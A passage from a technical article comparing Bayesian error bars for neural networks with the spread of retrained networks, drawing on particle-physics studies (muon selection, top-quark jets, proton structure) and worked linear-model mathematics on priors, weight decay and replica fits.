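| 2 | 154% | 94% | 1.6 |

So a perfect error bar would seem about right at 30% and much too wide above 100%. In all three rows the averaged bar is within about 10% of the standard deviation, so most of the discrepancy comes from the denominators. At σ_h = 2, the mean prediction is 0.30 instead of 0.20.

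The over-estimate is still real, because this effect is modest between 30% and 80% and reverses for very rare outcomes. But anyone who repeats the test should divide both error bars by the same number, or compare them on the logit scale.

### What the retrained networks had in common

Zhong and colleagues do not report how many muons each of the 100 networks trained on. The spread shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size, so networks trained on half as many muons would have a spread about 41% larger. The agreement at small uncertainties suggests that the samples were about as large as the original, since a large mismatch would have shifted all the points on the plot.

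The samples may also not have been independent. The average rate for single muons is 33.3%, with a quoted error of 0.1 percentage points, which implies about 220,000 muons, or up to about 900,000 allowing for rounding. A hundred separate samples of 50,000 would need 5 million. Either the physicists simulated many more events for this test, or the networks shared some of their muons, or the samples were smaller. Sharing would make the spread too small. If each network had a random 50,000 out of 220,000, the spread would be about 12% too low everywhere, and a correct Laplace bar would look too wide by a similar factor.

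They also don't mention whether the 100 networks used weight decay, which is optional in TMVA and off by default. Weight decay keeps weights that the data hardly determine close to zero, so networks trained with it should scatter less in sparse regions. The same Laplace bar could therefore look too wide against networks trained with weight decay and about right against networks trained without it.

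### A prior missing from the error bar

Another possible cause is that the program, like the published formula, omits the prior from the curvature matrix it uses for the error bars. In the source code of version 5.32 of ROOT, the data-analysis framework that includes TMVA, the program uses the prior when it chooses the strength of the weight decay. After training, it recomputes the matrix for the error bars without the prior and instead adds 0.000001 to each diagonal entry. A comment in the code describes this addition as a guard against numerical problems.

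For a combination of weights with curvature λ from the data and α from the prior, the variance should be 1/(λ + α). Without the prior, it is 1/λ. Leaving out the prior widens the standard deviation by 0.5% if λ is 100 times α, and by 41% if the two are equal. If λ is a ninth of α, the standard deviation is more than three times too large. If the data don't constrain a combination, the program gives it a standard deviation of 1,000.

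The omission can therefore make the bars far too wide where data are scarce and almost nowhere else, which is the pattern Zhong and colleagues observed. It would be an error in this program, not a failure of the Laplace approximation itself. We don't yet know whether it explains their result. That depends on how many of the 41 weights the 50,000 muons left poorly determined, and on whether the test used the same code. Repeating the test with the prior restored would be an easy way to find out.

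The code for an earlier release had a more obvious mistake. In *MethodMLP.cxx*, the file that defines the network, Danielowski, Hoecker and colleagues (2010) also left out the prior, and they added the variance of the logit instead of its square root. With σ_h = 0.1, this would make the error bar ten times too short. The published test cannot have used that version, because the agreement at small uncertainties would have been impossible. Zhong's talk lists the interface for error bars as still incomplete, and the later paper refers users to releases after 5.29. The square root was in place by version 5.32.

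### How far the 30% figure carries

The test had favourable conditions. There were more than 1,200 training muons per weight, and with only two inputs, 50,000 muons can cover most of the relevant input space. With more inputs, the same number of examples would leave a larger share of the space empty.

Retraining was also quick, at seven minutes per network, or about 12 hours for 100 networks on one computer. *On the potential of multivariate techniques for the determination of multidimensional efficiencies* (2016) describes a longer run of the same TMVA network, with five inputs, 15 hidden units and two samples of 230,000 events. It took two hours on a laptop, so 100 repetitions would take more than eight days.

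*Discrimination of neutron-γ in the low energy regime using machine learning* (2025) applied the network to a different task, telling neutrons from gamma rays. The current source file, *MethodMLP.cxx* by Danielowski, Hoecker and colleagues, still includes the error bars as an option. But physicists were slow to adopt per-event error bars. *Deep-Learning Jets with Uncertainties and More* (2019) described error bars for classification as not generally established, and presented its Bayesian networks as the first used for standard classification in particle physics.

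The 30% figure was observed for one network and one data set, and it depends on which outcome the network is set to predict. A muon with a 0.20 ± 0.06 chance of passing the cut has a relative uncertainty of 30%, but its chance of failing is 0.80 ± 0.06, a relative uncertainty of 7.5%. If Zhong and colleagues had labelled the failures 1 instead of the passes, the agreement for muons like this one would have ended at about 7.5%, even with the same network, data and error bar.

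## Other direct comparisons with retrained networks

The muon test covered one small network and one data set. Researchers began comparing the same kinds of error bar in the 1990s and have since done so for image classifiers and for much larger networks in particle physics. Some found the Bayesian error bar too wide and others too narrow, often depending on how they had retrained the networks.

### Whether the starting weights should count

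Tibshirani (1996), in *A Comparison of Some Error Estimates for Neural Network Models*, compared several estimates of the standard error of a network's prediction, including the delta method, the sandwich estimator and bootstrap estimates. The delta method is the statisticians' name for a linearised error bar built from the Hessian. The sandwich estimator puts the scatter of the training gradients between two copies of the inverse Hessian, which makes it more robust when the network cannot represent the true relationship.

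Dybowski and Roberts (2001) explain two forms of bootstrap for medical applications in *Confidence Intervals and Prediction Intervals for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. The pairs bootstrap resamples whole examples. The residual bootstrap keeps the inputs fixed and adds randomly selected residuals (the differences between the outcomes and the fitted curve) to the curve. It resembles the replica fits of particle physics, except that the noise is added to the fit instead of the measurements. It also assumes that the noise has the same distribution at every input.

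Tibshirani found that the bootstrap methods performed best, partly because they capture the variability due to the choice of starting weights. The delta method misses this variability because it covers only one solution. Dybowski and Roberts add that the delta method has to invert the Hessian, which can fail.

Rivals and Personnaz (2000), in *Construction of confidence intervals for neural networks based on least squares estimation*, objected that this advantage comes from incomplete training. In their view, the error bar should describe the best fit, the lowest minimum of the loss, but a single training run often stops at a higher minimum. A bootstrap with one run per resampled data set therefore adds variation from failed training to the spread, an over-estimate they call "pathological". They see it in two of Tibshirani's examples. They argue that the reference values there also came from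 one run per data set, so those values were too large for the same reason and hid the over-estimate.

Rivals and Personnaz simulated up to 10,000 data sets with the same inputs and fresh noise, fitted a network to each, and used the variance of the predictions as the reference for their error bars. For one of the simulated curves, they trained the network 5 to 30 times on each data set and kept the run with the lowest loss. They computed their error bars with the delta method and the Gauss-Newton matrix, which amounts to using a Laplace error bar without a prior.

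With 50 examples and a network with seven weights, the error bar closely followed the reference over the whole input range. With two inputs, 100 examples and nine weights, it was satisfactory except near one corner, where the inputs were sparser and the function was steep. In another test, Rivals and Personnaz had to choose the size of the network from the data, which were 200 noisy points from a wavy curve. The error bar was accurate there too.

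They then compared the Gauss-Newton, Hessian and sandwich versions on a single hyperbolic tangent unit with 30 examples. The three estimates were similar, and all were too large, mainly because the estimated noise variance was 25% to 32% too high, an ordinary fluctuation for 30 points. When the true curve was steep, the fitted slope was 6.58 instead of 5, which made the overestimate worse. Since the network was correct by construction, this test could not show the sandwich estimator's main advantage.

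The bootstrap did badly in their tests. On the problem with 50 examples, they resampled the data 300 times and started each training from good weights, once from the true weights and once from those of the original fit. The bootstrap variance was still far from the reference, and using 1,000 resamples did not improve it. They therefore question the claim, which they attribute to Heskes among others, that the bootstrap is especially good for small data sets.

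Rivals and Personnaz obtained these results under strict conditions. They reject weight decay and early stopping because both bias the fit, and they discard any network with weights that the data cannot determine. On the wavy curve with 200 points, this rule excluded networks with more than six hidden units. With only 30 points, their procedure selected a network with two hidden units, too few for the curve. The error bar still came close to the reference variance from retrained networks. But the network missed the true curve over half of the input range, where the error bar was small, so the interval was wrong there.

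A related effect appeared in 69 industrial measurements of a material's elasticity. The error bar was surprisingly small in a large region with very few examples. The network's output was nearly flat there and hardly depended on most of the weights. So a small error bar in a sparse region can simply reflect the shape of the fitted function.

Both sides of this dispute seem right, but about different procedures. If someone trains a network once and uses it, the random starting weights contribute to the error in its predictions, so Tibshirani is right to count their effect. If they train 30 times and keep the best run, most of that variation disappears. Nobody can check that training a large modern network has found the lowest minimum, so Tibshirani's position fits current practice better. It also implies that a Laplace error bar around a single solution should tend to be too narrow compared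 with the spread of networks trained from random starting weights. In the muon test, every network had a new random seed, yet the Laplace bar was still too wide at large uncertainties, so something else must have outweighed this effect.

How much the starting weights matter varies between problems. On data from the New York Stock Exchange, Weigend and Lebaron found that changing the split between training, validation and test data moved the results significantly more than changing the starting weights or the architecture. In Jain and Bates's four classification tasks, the random seed contributed more than the data. Physicists are still studying the uncertainty from the starting weights on its own, as in *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn, 2025).

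In *Confidence Estimation Methods for Neural Networks*, Papadopoulos, Edwards and Murray (2000) counted how often 95% prediction intervals contained held-out outcomes, which avoided the question of a reference spread. They used three artificial data sets with 120 training examples each, and a fourth with 369 training measurements of how much paper curls after manufacture. The bootstrap intervals contained slightly more than 95% of the outcomes on all four data sets. The approximate Bayesian intervals did better on the paper data and one artificial set, while the bootstrap did well on the other two.

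Papadopoulos and colleagues suspect that their groups of 20 networks were too small. Another possible cause is that each interval was centred on the average of the 20 predictions, while its width included the scatter of single networks. Averaging removes much of the scatter due to starting weights, so the intervals may have been wider than necessary. They are also prediction intervals, which also cover noise in the data, so they are only a rough test of the epistemic part.

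### A high correlation with the wrong scale

Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues (2021) made the comparison on two image classifiers in *A Comparison of the Delta Method and the Bootstrap in Deep Learning Classification*. One network had 93,322 weights and learned to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. It was right on about 98% of test images. The other had 122,570 weights and classified the photographs in CIFAR-10, with a test accuracy of about 68%.

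Their covariance matrix for the weights was

Σ = (1/N) [ (1/N) Σₙ cₙcₙᵀ + λI ]⁻¹,

where cₙ is the gradient of the loss on example n and λ is the strength of the weight decay. This differs from the Gauss-Newton matrix because it uses the gradients of the loss instead of those of the network's output. For a yes-or-no outcome, each example then has the weight (pₙ − yₙ)² instead of pₙ(1 − pₙ). The two are equal on average if the predicted probabilities are correct. Unlike the program in the muon test, this formula includes the prior.

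To make the calculation feasible, Nilsen and colleagues kept only the K most important directions in weight space, up to 1,500 for MNIST and 2,500 for CIFAR-10. They compared the results with 100 networks, each trained on a bootstrap sample. The networks started from different random weights in one version of the comparison and from the same weights in the other. They also trained 16 networks on the original data from different starting weights and computed the delta error bar for each.

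They then plotted the bootstrap standard deviation against the delta error bar for each of the ten class probabilities of every test image, and fitted a straight line. For the first of the 16 networks and a bootstrap with varied starting weights, the squared correlation was 0.94 on MNIST and 0.90 on CIFAR-10. The lines passed through zero. Compared with the bootstrap, the delta error bar was too wide on MNIST, where the slope was below 1, and too narrow on CIFAR-10, where it was above 1.

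A correlation cannot detect this kind of error, because doubling every delta error bar would halve the slope but leave the correlation unchanged. With the smallest K they tried, the squared correlation on MNIST was already 0.90, and adding directions raised it by only about 0.04. A larger K mainly changed the overall size of the error bars, which settled only at about K = 600 on MNIST and K = 1,000 on CIFAR-10. Someone who looked only at the correlation might therefore have chosen too small a K.

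The correlation may also be partly due to the use of probabilities. As in the small-error rule, both error bars contain the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a predicted probability of 0.5 and 0.0099 for a probability of 0.01. Most of the ten class probabilities for an easy image are close to zero, so both methods give them tiny error bars. The error bars could therefore correlate well even if the two methods disagreed considerably on the logit scale. Such a correlation is useful for ranking predictions from most to least certain, but it doesn't justify reading the error bar as a number of percentage points.

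Nilsen and colleagues attribute the difference in sign between the two data sets to training on CIFAR-10, which seems to reach minima of more varied quality. The final training loss of the bootstrap networks was 1.248 ± 0.042 (two standard deviations) with varied starting weights, and the range was ±0.018 with identical ones. The delta error bar also varied more across the 16 networks than it did on MNIST. Nilsen and colleagues conclude that the delta method misses the extra variance from reaching different minima, as Tibshirani's result would suggest. In line with this, varying the starting weights increased the bootstrap spread and slightly improved the correlation.

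They do not explain the over-estimate on MNIST. Weight decay is a plausible cause, as it was in the muon test. With λ = 0.01 and MNIST's 60,000 training images, it corresponds to a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of only about 0.04 for each weight. The formula gives weights that the data do not determine this full standard deviation, but training pulls them towards zero in every network.

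The slope and the correlation hardly changed beyond about 50 bootstrap networks, which is within the range of 25 to 200 that Dybowski and Roberts give as typical for a bootstrap standard error. Training and applying 50 networks took 4 hours 9 minutes for MNIST and 7 hours 38 minutes for CIFAR-10, while the delta method took 54 minutes and 1 hour 19 minutes. It might be sensible to train a modest number of networks once, use them to correct the scale of the delta error bars, and then use the delta method alone. Each problem would need its own correction, since the two data sets needed corrections in opposite directions.

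### Particle jets, weight decay and dropout

Two particle physics studies compared retrained networks with variational inference that used an independent Gaussian for each weight. They show how much the choice of training method can change the retraining spread, but they don't test the curvature formula because they didn't use the Laplace approximation.

The task in the 2019 study *Deep-Learning Jets with Uncertainties and More* was to recognise which jets (narrow sprays of particles) came from top quarks, the heaviest known elementary particles. The network received a 40 × 40 image of each jet and had two hidden layers of 100 units and about 170,000 weights. The physicists simulated 9.5 million top-quark jets and as many ordinary ones, enough to train 100 conventional networks on separate samples. For each of 4,000 jets, they compared the mean and standard deviation of the 100 outputs with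 those of the Bayesian network.

The means agreed closely, but how well the standard deviations agreed depended on the strength of the weight decay. The physicists calculated that a strength of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ corresponds to the prior of their Bayesian network. With this value, the retraining spread was slightly larger than the Bayesian error bar. The best agreement came at 10⁻⁴, 40 times stronger. At much larger values, the retrained networks varied far too little.

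Dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step to prevent overfitting, had a similar effect. With the weight decay back at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and a dropout rate of 0.1, the retraining spread was slightly larger than the Bayesian error bar. A rate of 0.3 gave what the physicists call excellent agreement, and a rate of 0.5 made the spread too small.

The physicists had no formula for the dropout rate that would match the Bayesian network, so they tried three rates, and one worked. The agreement in overall size is therefore partly a result of tuning. Tuning cannot explain why the error bar and the spread also agree for individual jets, although here too the factor p(1 − p) contributes to that agreement. The fairest comparison probably uses the calculated weight decay and no dropout, and there the Bayesian error bar was a little too narrow.

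In another check, the physicists retrained the Bayesian network itself many times and used only the mean of each weight's Gaussian. The networks' probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning that an output of 80% did not correspond to 80% top-quark jets. Here too, the spread of the networks matched the Bayesian error bars only after an adjustment, in which the physicists rescaled the logits to fix the calibration.

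Another result raises doubts about the size of the Bayesian error bar. For jets with a predicted probability near 0.5, the error bar fell from 16 to 12 percentage points when the training sample grew from 100,000 to 1.2 million jets. A purely statistical uncertainty would shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, to below 5 points. The comparison is imperfect because the larger training sample may change which jets have predictions near 0.5. Still, comparing the error bar with retrained networks at both sample sizes would have been more informative than doing so at only one.

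In *Per-Object Systematics using Deep-Learned Calibration*, Kasieczka, Luchmann and colleagues (2020) made that kind of comparison for a different task, estimating the momentum of the top quark in a jet. Momentum is not capped at 1, so the sigmoid could not distort the error bars. For each jet, their network output a best estimate and a width for the noise, so they could separate the noise from the epistemic uncertainty.

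They trained Bayesian networks on samples of between 2,000 and 1 million jets, and tested them on jets in a narrow momentum range, 600 to 620 GeV. The noise levelled off at about 50 GeV, while the epistemic error bar approached zero for the largest samples. To measure the retraining spread, they trained sets of 40 conventional networks with the same layout. The two methods agreed well for large samples. For small samples, the retraining spread was slightly lower than the Bayesian error bar, which is the opposite of the 2019 result at the calculated weight decay.

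The training method affected this comparison too. Kasieczka and colleagues explain that networks which fit the noise in their examples underestimate that noise and vary too much from one training to the next. To prevent this, they used a dropout rate of 0.1, a compromise between accuracy and overfitting, and the conventional networks' noise estimate depended on that choice. Early stopping offered little protection because they ended training when the loss on the *training* data stopped improving, which shows only that training has converged. Early stopping usually monitors held-out data to detect overfitting.

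They also intended to match the weight decay to the prior, but the published formula divides by the prior's standard deviation instead of its variance. With their standard deviation of 0.1, that would make the weight decay ten times too weak. This may only be a misprint. If they did use the weaker value, the conventional networks could vary more than the prior implied, and the spread of properly matched networks would probably have been even further below the Bayesian error bar.

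The agreement for large samples is also less impressive than it sounds. Kasieczka and colleagues describe the samples as statistically independent, but they had only 2.2 million jets in total, so 40 samples of more than 55,000 must have shared jets. With 500,000 jets per network, random sharing would make the part of the spread due to the data about 12% too small. Both uncertainties are also close to zero on a scale that includes 50 GeV of noise, so even a large relative difference between them would be hard to see. For small samples, a slight shortfall could partly be chance, because a standard deviation from 40 networks has a random error of about 11%.

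Their comparison also averaged over jets from the middle of the momentum range. In a separate test, they found that the Bayesian error bar was larger for jets with unusually many particles, which were rare in the training data. They did not check whether the 40 networks disagreed more about those jets. A jet-by-jet plot like the one from 2019 would have shown whether the two methods agree for rare inputs as well as on average.

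### How much data each weight had

These studies used very different amounts of data for the size of their networks. Dividing the number of training examples by the number of weights gives a rough way to put them in order:

| Comparison | Examples per weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Muon test, 2011 | 1,200 | Good agreement up to 30% relative uncertainty, then Bayesian bar too wide |
| Kasieczka and colleagues, largest samples | 17 | Good agreement |
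| Rivals and Personnaz | 4 to 15 | Mostly good agreement |
| *Deep-Learning Jets with Uncertainties and More* | about 1 | Bayesian bar slightly too narrow at the calculated weight decay |
| Nilsen and colleagues, MNIST | 0.6 | Bayesian bar too wide |
| Nilsen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | Bayesian bar too narrow |
| Kasieczka and colleagues, smallest samples | 0.03 | Bayesian bar slightly too wide |

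The agreement is best where there are several examples for each weight. With about one example per weight or fewer, the Bayesian error bar can be too wide or too narrow. The ratio of examples to weights is only a rough guide, because the data may determine far fewer combinations of weights than there are weights, and because the ratio averages over all inputs. The muon network had by far the most data per weight, but its error bar still differed from the spread of its retrained copies in the sparse parts of the input space.

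The changes of sign make sense if at least two effects act in opposite directions. An error bar computed around one solution leaves out the differences between solutions, so it is too narrow compared with the spread of networks that start from different weights. Strong weight decay or dropout makes the retrained networks more alike, so the same error bar looks too wide. Which effect is larger depends on the data, the network and the training settings, so the over-estimate in the muon test is not a general property of Bayesian error bars.

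## What the mathematics says about when the two should agree

In the direct comparisons, the prior, the starting weights and the shape of the network all affected the result at the same time. In models simple enough to solve on paper, each effect can be worked out separately. We start with a model in which refits and the posterior agree exactly.

### A linear model with a flat prior

Suppose that the predictions for the training examples are linear in the weights. They form a vector Jw, where J is a fixed matrix, and the observed outcomes d scatter around it with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². The least-squares fit is

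ŵ = (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀd.

A replica fit adds fresh noise ε to the outcomes, which moves the best fit by (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀε. Over many replicas, the best fits have a Gaussian distribution with mean ŵ and covariance matrix σ²(JᵀJ)⁻¹.

A flat prior gives all weight settings the same density, so the negative log posterior is ‖d − Jw‖²/(2σ²) up to a constant. This is quadratic in w, with its minimum at ŵ and curvature JᵀJ/σ², so the posterior is also a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance σ²(JᵀJ)⁻¹. The two distributions are therefore identical and give the same error bar for every prediction. For n measurements of a single constant, both variances are σ²/n. Fits to fresh data with the same inputs also have covariance σ²(JᵀJ)⁻¹, but they centre on the true weights instead of ŵ.

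The match holds only if the data determine every weight, every fit reaches the minimum, and each fit uses new noise. A deep ensemble, whose members all train on the same outcomes, has no spread in this model because the loss has only one minimum and every network reaches it. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior*, show that 50 networks without a hidden layer, fitted to a noisy sine curve, all give the same straight line.

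### What a prior changes

A Gaussian prior breaks the match. Consider a single direction in weight space, with w the position along it. Let h be the precision (one over the variance) with which the data alone determine w, and let λ be the precision of a prior centred on zero. The prior precision is the α of the Laplace formulas, and h no longer stands for the logit. If the data alone favour the value w_d, training with the matching weight decay minimises

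½h(w − w_d)² + ½λw²,

and the best fit is ŵ = h w_d/(h + λ).

The curvature of this function is h + λ, so the posterior variance is 1/(h + λ). New noise makes w_d vary with variance 1/h, but weight decay shrinks the variation by the factor h/(h + λ). The variance of the refits is therefore

(h/(h + λ))² × 1/h = h/(h + λ)².

The posterior standard deviation is larger than that of the refits by a factor of √(1 + λ/h). In units of the prior's standard deviation, the values are:

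| Data precision h | Posterior | Refits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9λ | 0.32 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| λ | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| λ/9 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.16 |

The posterior narrows steadily as the data become more precise, but the spread of the refits does not. It is 0.30 both when the data are nine times as precise as the prior and when they are one-ninth as precise. The refits agree in the first case because the data determine the weight, and in the second because weight decay pulls them all towards zero. The spread alone doesn't show which case applies.

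Where the data constrain the network poorly, even an exact posterior is wider than the retraining spread. An extreme case is the two-weight model with all 625 examples at x = 0, where the data don't determine the slope. With a prior strength of 1, the logit at x = 5 had a posterior standard deviation of about 5. Every refit sets the slope to zero, so the refits' logits at x = 5 have a standard deviation of only 0.1.

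The extra width has a clear meaning. If the true weight is w₀, the refits centre on h w₀/(h + λ), so they share an error of λw₀/(h + λ) that their spread does not include. The prior says that w₀² is 1/λ on average, which makes the average squared error λ/(h + λ)². Adding the variance of the refits gives

λ/(h + λ)² + h/(h + λ)² = 1/(h + λ),

which is the posterior variance. The Bayesian error bar thus includes the shared pull towards zero, on the assumption that the true weights really are about as large as the prior expects.

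That assumption can be badly wrong for a particular weight. With h = λ/9 as before, if the true weight is zero, the refits scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.30, and the posterior's standard deviation of 0.95 is needlessly wide. If the true weight is 2, the refits have the same standard deviation of 0.30 but centre on 0.2, which is 1.8 below the true value.

With many weights, let H be the curvature matrix from the data and A = H + λI the full one. The posterior covariance is A⁻¹, and that of the refits is

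A⁻¹HA⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − λA⁻².

In a linear model with matching weight decay, the posterior error bar is therefore at least as wide as the spread of the refits at every input. Let s be the posterior variance of a prediction divided by its prior variance. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the posterior standard deviation is at least 1/√(1 − s) times the standard deviation of the refits, with equality for a single direction.

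This bound helps explain why agreement is usually good when the relative uncertainty is small. For rare outcomes, the relative uncertainty is roughly the error bar on the logit. If the prior gives the logit a standard deviation of 1, the posterior error bar must be at least 5% wider than the spread at a relative uncertainty of 30%, and at least 67% wider at 80%. But with a prior standard deviation of 5, the minimum excess at 80% is only about 1%. The minimum excess therefore depends on how large the relative uncertainty is compared with the width of the prior. In the original two-weight example, where the examples were spread out, the relative uncertainty at x = 5 was 80%, yet a prior strength of 1 would make the two standard deviations differ by only 2%.

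This result holds only if both calculations use the same prior. If the networks are retrained without weight decay, their variance is 1/h, and the Bayesian error bar is narrower than their spread. At h = λ/9, the retrained networks would have a standard deviation of 3, compared with 0.95 for the posterior, provided training reached the minimum. If instead the retraining uses weight decay but the error bar omits the prior, the ratio of the error bar to the spread becomes 1 + λ/h. This ratio is 2 at h = λ and 10 at h = λ/9, so the omission in the muon program could have produced a large excess.

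The formula fits Nilsen and colleagues' wide error bars on MNIST, but not the 2019 jet study, where the spread at the matching weight decay was slightly larger than the Bayesian error bar. The most likely reasons are random starting weights and the variational approximation, which the linear calculation leaves out.

### Giving each network its own prior draw

If a shared pull towards zero makes the networks too similar, one remedy is to pull each network towards a different point. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proposed this in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* for programs that learn by trial and error. Such a program needs a way to identify what it has not yet explored. If it has never found a reward, every member of a bootstrap ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere. Resampling the data cannot prevent this, because every observed reward is zero.

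In their method, each network receives outcomes with fresh Gaussian noise and its own random weight setting w̃, drawn from the prior. Training then penalises the distance from w̃ instead of the distance from zero. In the one-direction model, the best fit becomes

ŵ = (h w_d + λw̃)/(h + λ).

The noise contributes h/(h + λ)² to the variance, as before, and the random targets contribute λ/(h + λ)². The total is the posterior variance. Osband and colleagues prove that for any linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, each network trained this way is an exact draw from the posterior.

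For nonlinear networks the draws are no longer exact. Osband and colleagues also describe a second version, which adds a fixed random network to each trainable one and trains the sum to fit the data. The two versions are equivalent in a linear model, but in their experiments with deep networks, adding a random function worked significantly better than using random targets for the weights. They suggest that it is easier to express a prior belief about a few outputs than about a huge number of weights. They also suggest that it helps to separate the prior from the starting weights, because those weights also affect training.

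*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2018) uses the random targets, which it calls anchors, but leaves out the noise. This is convenient for yes-or-no outcomes, where adding Gaussian noise makes little sense. The variance is then only λ/(h + λ)², which makes the standard deviation √(λ/(h + λ)) times that of the posterior. The factor is 0.95 at h = λ/9, 0.71 at h = λ and 0.32 at h = 9λ. Anchors alone therefore nearly match the posterior's spread when h is much smaller than λ and fall well short when h is much larger, which is the reverse of ordinary refits.

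Pearce and colleagues prove that anchoring generally gives too small a variance. The variance is exact for weights that don't affect the training predictions, though they may affect new ones. It is also exact when weights compensate for each other perfectly, for example when the data determine the sum of two weights but not their difference. Drawing the anchors from a wider distribution, with variance 1/λ + h/λ², would give the correct variance in every case, but this requires knowing h beforehand.

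They argue that real networks partly meet the conditions for exactness, and in their plots the anchored ensembles look very similar to exact Bayesian predictions. But errors are easy to miss in such plots, because anchoring is most accurate where the uncertainty is large, and an error bar that is three times too small is hard to notice if the correct one is already narrow. Someone who wants retrained networks to reproduce a posterior at every input should vary both the noise and the targets.

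### When the model is not linear

A neural network is not linear in its weights, so refits and posterior can differ even with a flat prior. Mark Costantini calculates the difference in *Propagating data noise through the fit*. Let T(w) be the vector of predictions, J the matrix of its first derivatives at the best fit, and r = T(ŵ) − d the residuals. At the minimum of the squared error, the slope is zero:

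Jᵀ(T(ŵ) − d) = 0.

If the outcomes change by a small amount ε, the best fit has to move so that this equation remains true. Differentiating the equation gives the size of the move δŵ:

A δŵ = Jᵀε, where A = JᵀJ + R and R = Σₐ rₐHₐ.

Here Hₐ is the matrix of second derivatives of prediction a. The matrix JᵀJ is the Gauss-Newton matrix without the factor 1/σ², and R is the residual-weighted Hessian, the part that the Gauss-Newton approximation drops. For small noise, the covariance matrices are

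refits: σ²A⁻¹JᵀJA⁻¹

posterior: σ²A⁻¹

and the refits' covariance minus the posterior's is −σ²A⁻¹RA⁻¹.

This has the same form as the result for a prior. In a direction where JᵀJ has the value G, the posterior standard deviation is √(1 + R/G) times that of the refits. Unlike a prior's contribution, R can be negative, and the refits then spread more widely than the posterior. With a prior, R in this formula becomes R + λσ².

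R matters little under the same conditions that make the Gauss-Newton approximation accurate. When the model is correct and is fitted to N examples with independent noise, R typically grows like √N while G grows like N, so the difference shrinks in any direction that the data determine. The difference can remain large in directions where G is small, which is also where the prior matters most.

A model with a single parameter θ shows that the effect can go either way. The model predicts the point (cos θ, sin θ), which always lies on a circle of radius 1. The data are one measured point at distance D from the centre, with noise σ in each coordinate. The best-fit θ is the direction of the measured point. Noise at right angles to that direction changes θ by about σ/D, so the refits have variance σ²/D². For this model, R = D − 1 and A = D, so the posterior variance is σ²/D.

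| Distance D | Refits | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4σ² | 2σ² |
| 1 | σ² | σ² |
| 2 | 0.25σ² | 0.5σ² |

The refits have a larger spread than the posterior inside the circle and a smaller one outside it. The Gauss-Newton matrix alone would give σ² in all three rows.

The cases where the two error bars disagree are very poor fits, though. With σ = 0.1, a point at distance 2 lies ten standard deviations from anything the model can produce. A point one standard deviation outside the circle, at D = 1.1, would make the error bars differ by only 5%. Large disagreements from this source should therefore mean that the model fits the data poorly, or that the noise is so large that the model curves noticeably within the noise's range.

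The result is more drastic for a model that predicts θ² for a single measurement, when noise has made the measured value d negative. The prediction cannot go below zero, so the best fit is θ = 0. A small change in d leaves it there, so to leading order the refits have no spread. The posterior still has a variance of σ²/(2|d|), because values of θ near zero fit almost as well. With d = −1 and σ = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.35.

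*The Monte Carlo replica method* gives the exact distribution of the refits, which is a spike at zero plus a smooth part from the replicas whose noise pushed the value above zero. In the example above, about 98% of replicas would return exactly zero. Even if the measurement were only one standard deviation below zero, 84% would. Someone who saw these refits without knowing the model might conclude that the data constrain θ very tightly.

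If d is positive, there are two equally good fits, at √d and −√d, and which one a refit finds depends on the starting point. Costantini's derivation assumes that all replicas start from the same point, so their spread describes only one of the posterior's two peaks. It also assumes that the best fit is an isolated minimum. A network with more weights than examples often has valleys of equally good fits, and the formula then can't be used without a prior.

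### A test on the structure of the proton

Costantini, Madigan and colleagues (2024), in *A critical study of the Monte Carlo replica method*, examined how much this matters in particle physics. They first derived the exact distribution of replica fits. For most parameter values, it is the flat-prior posterior multiplied by a factor that depends on the parameters, and it can also have spikes like the parabola's. A Bayesian would get the same distribution only by choosing that complicated factor as the prior, and Costantini and colleagues see no likely reason to do so.

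Their main test concerned the distributions of quarks and gluons inside the proton, as functions of x, the fraction of the proton's momentum that each particle carries. The predicted rates are linear in these distributions when electrons or similar particles scatter off protons, but quadratic when two protons collide, because each proton contributes a quark or gluon.

Costantini and colleagues chose a linear model rather than a neural network so that any disagreement had to come from the quadratic predictions. The model described three distributions by their values at 12 points each, with straight lines in between, which makes 36 parameters. The researchers generated artificial data from known distributions and compared replica fits with samples drawn from the posterior by nested sampling, using uniform priors.

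| Data | Number of points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering off protons | 2,968 | Near-perfect agreement |
| Proton–proton collisions | 1,027 | Replica uncertainty up to about 90% too small |
| Both | 3,995 | Replica uncertainty up to about 60% too small |

The spread of the replicas understated the uncertainty most for the gluon distribution at small x, where the Bayesian error bar was ten times as wide. With both kinds of data, it was still two and a half times as wide. At medium and large x, the two methods agreed well in all three fits.

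Costantini and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the good agreement. If the data determine a value v well, it can differ from the best fit v* only by a small amount δ, and

(v* + δ)² = v*² + 2v*δ + δ².

Without the last term, the prediction is linear in δ and the two methods match. The ratio of the last term to the linear one is δ/(2v*), half the relative deviation. The last term is therefore a 5% correction if δ is 10% of v*, and a 50% correction if δ is as large as v*. This explanation seems convincing for this model and gives a second reason why relative uncertainty is a useful guide. A network is nonlinear in more complicated ways, but the same reasoning applies to any smooth model whose weights can move only a little.

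In another test, Costantini and colleagues fitted 25 coefficients that describe possible new interactions of the top quark to 175 measurements. The predictions for these measurements also contain terms quadratic in the coefficients. The replica intervals were much too narrow for some coefficients and too wide for others, and several had shifted. They report that the developers of the fitting code they used have since withdrawn the replica option and stress that it is reliable only for linear fits.

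The 90% figure can't yet be applied to real proton fits. The NNPDF collaboration, the most prominent user of replicas, fits a neural network to actual data, and Costantini and colleagues emphasise that nobody knows how large any disagreement is there. Real fits also usually hold back part of the data to decide when to stop training. In the linear test, holding back a random quarter for each replica made the replica uncertainties too large. In the proton–proton fit, it made some distributions more uncertain and others less.

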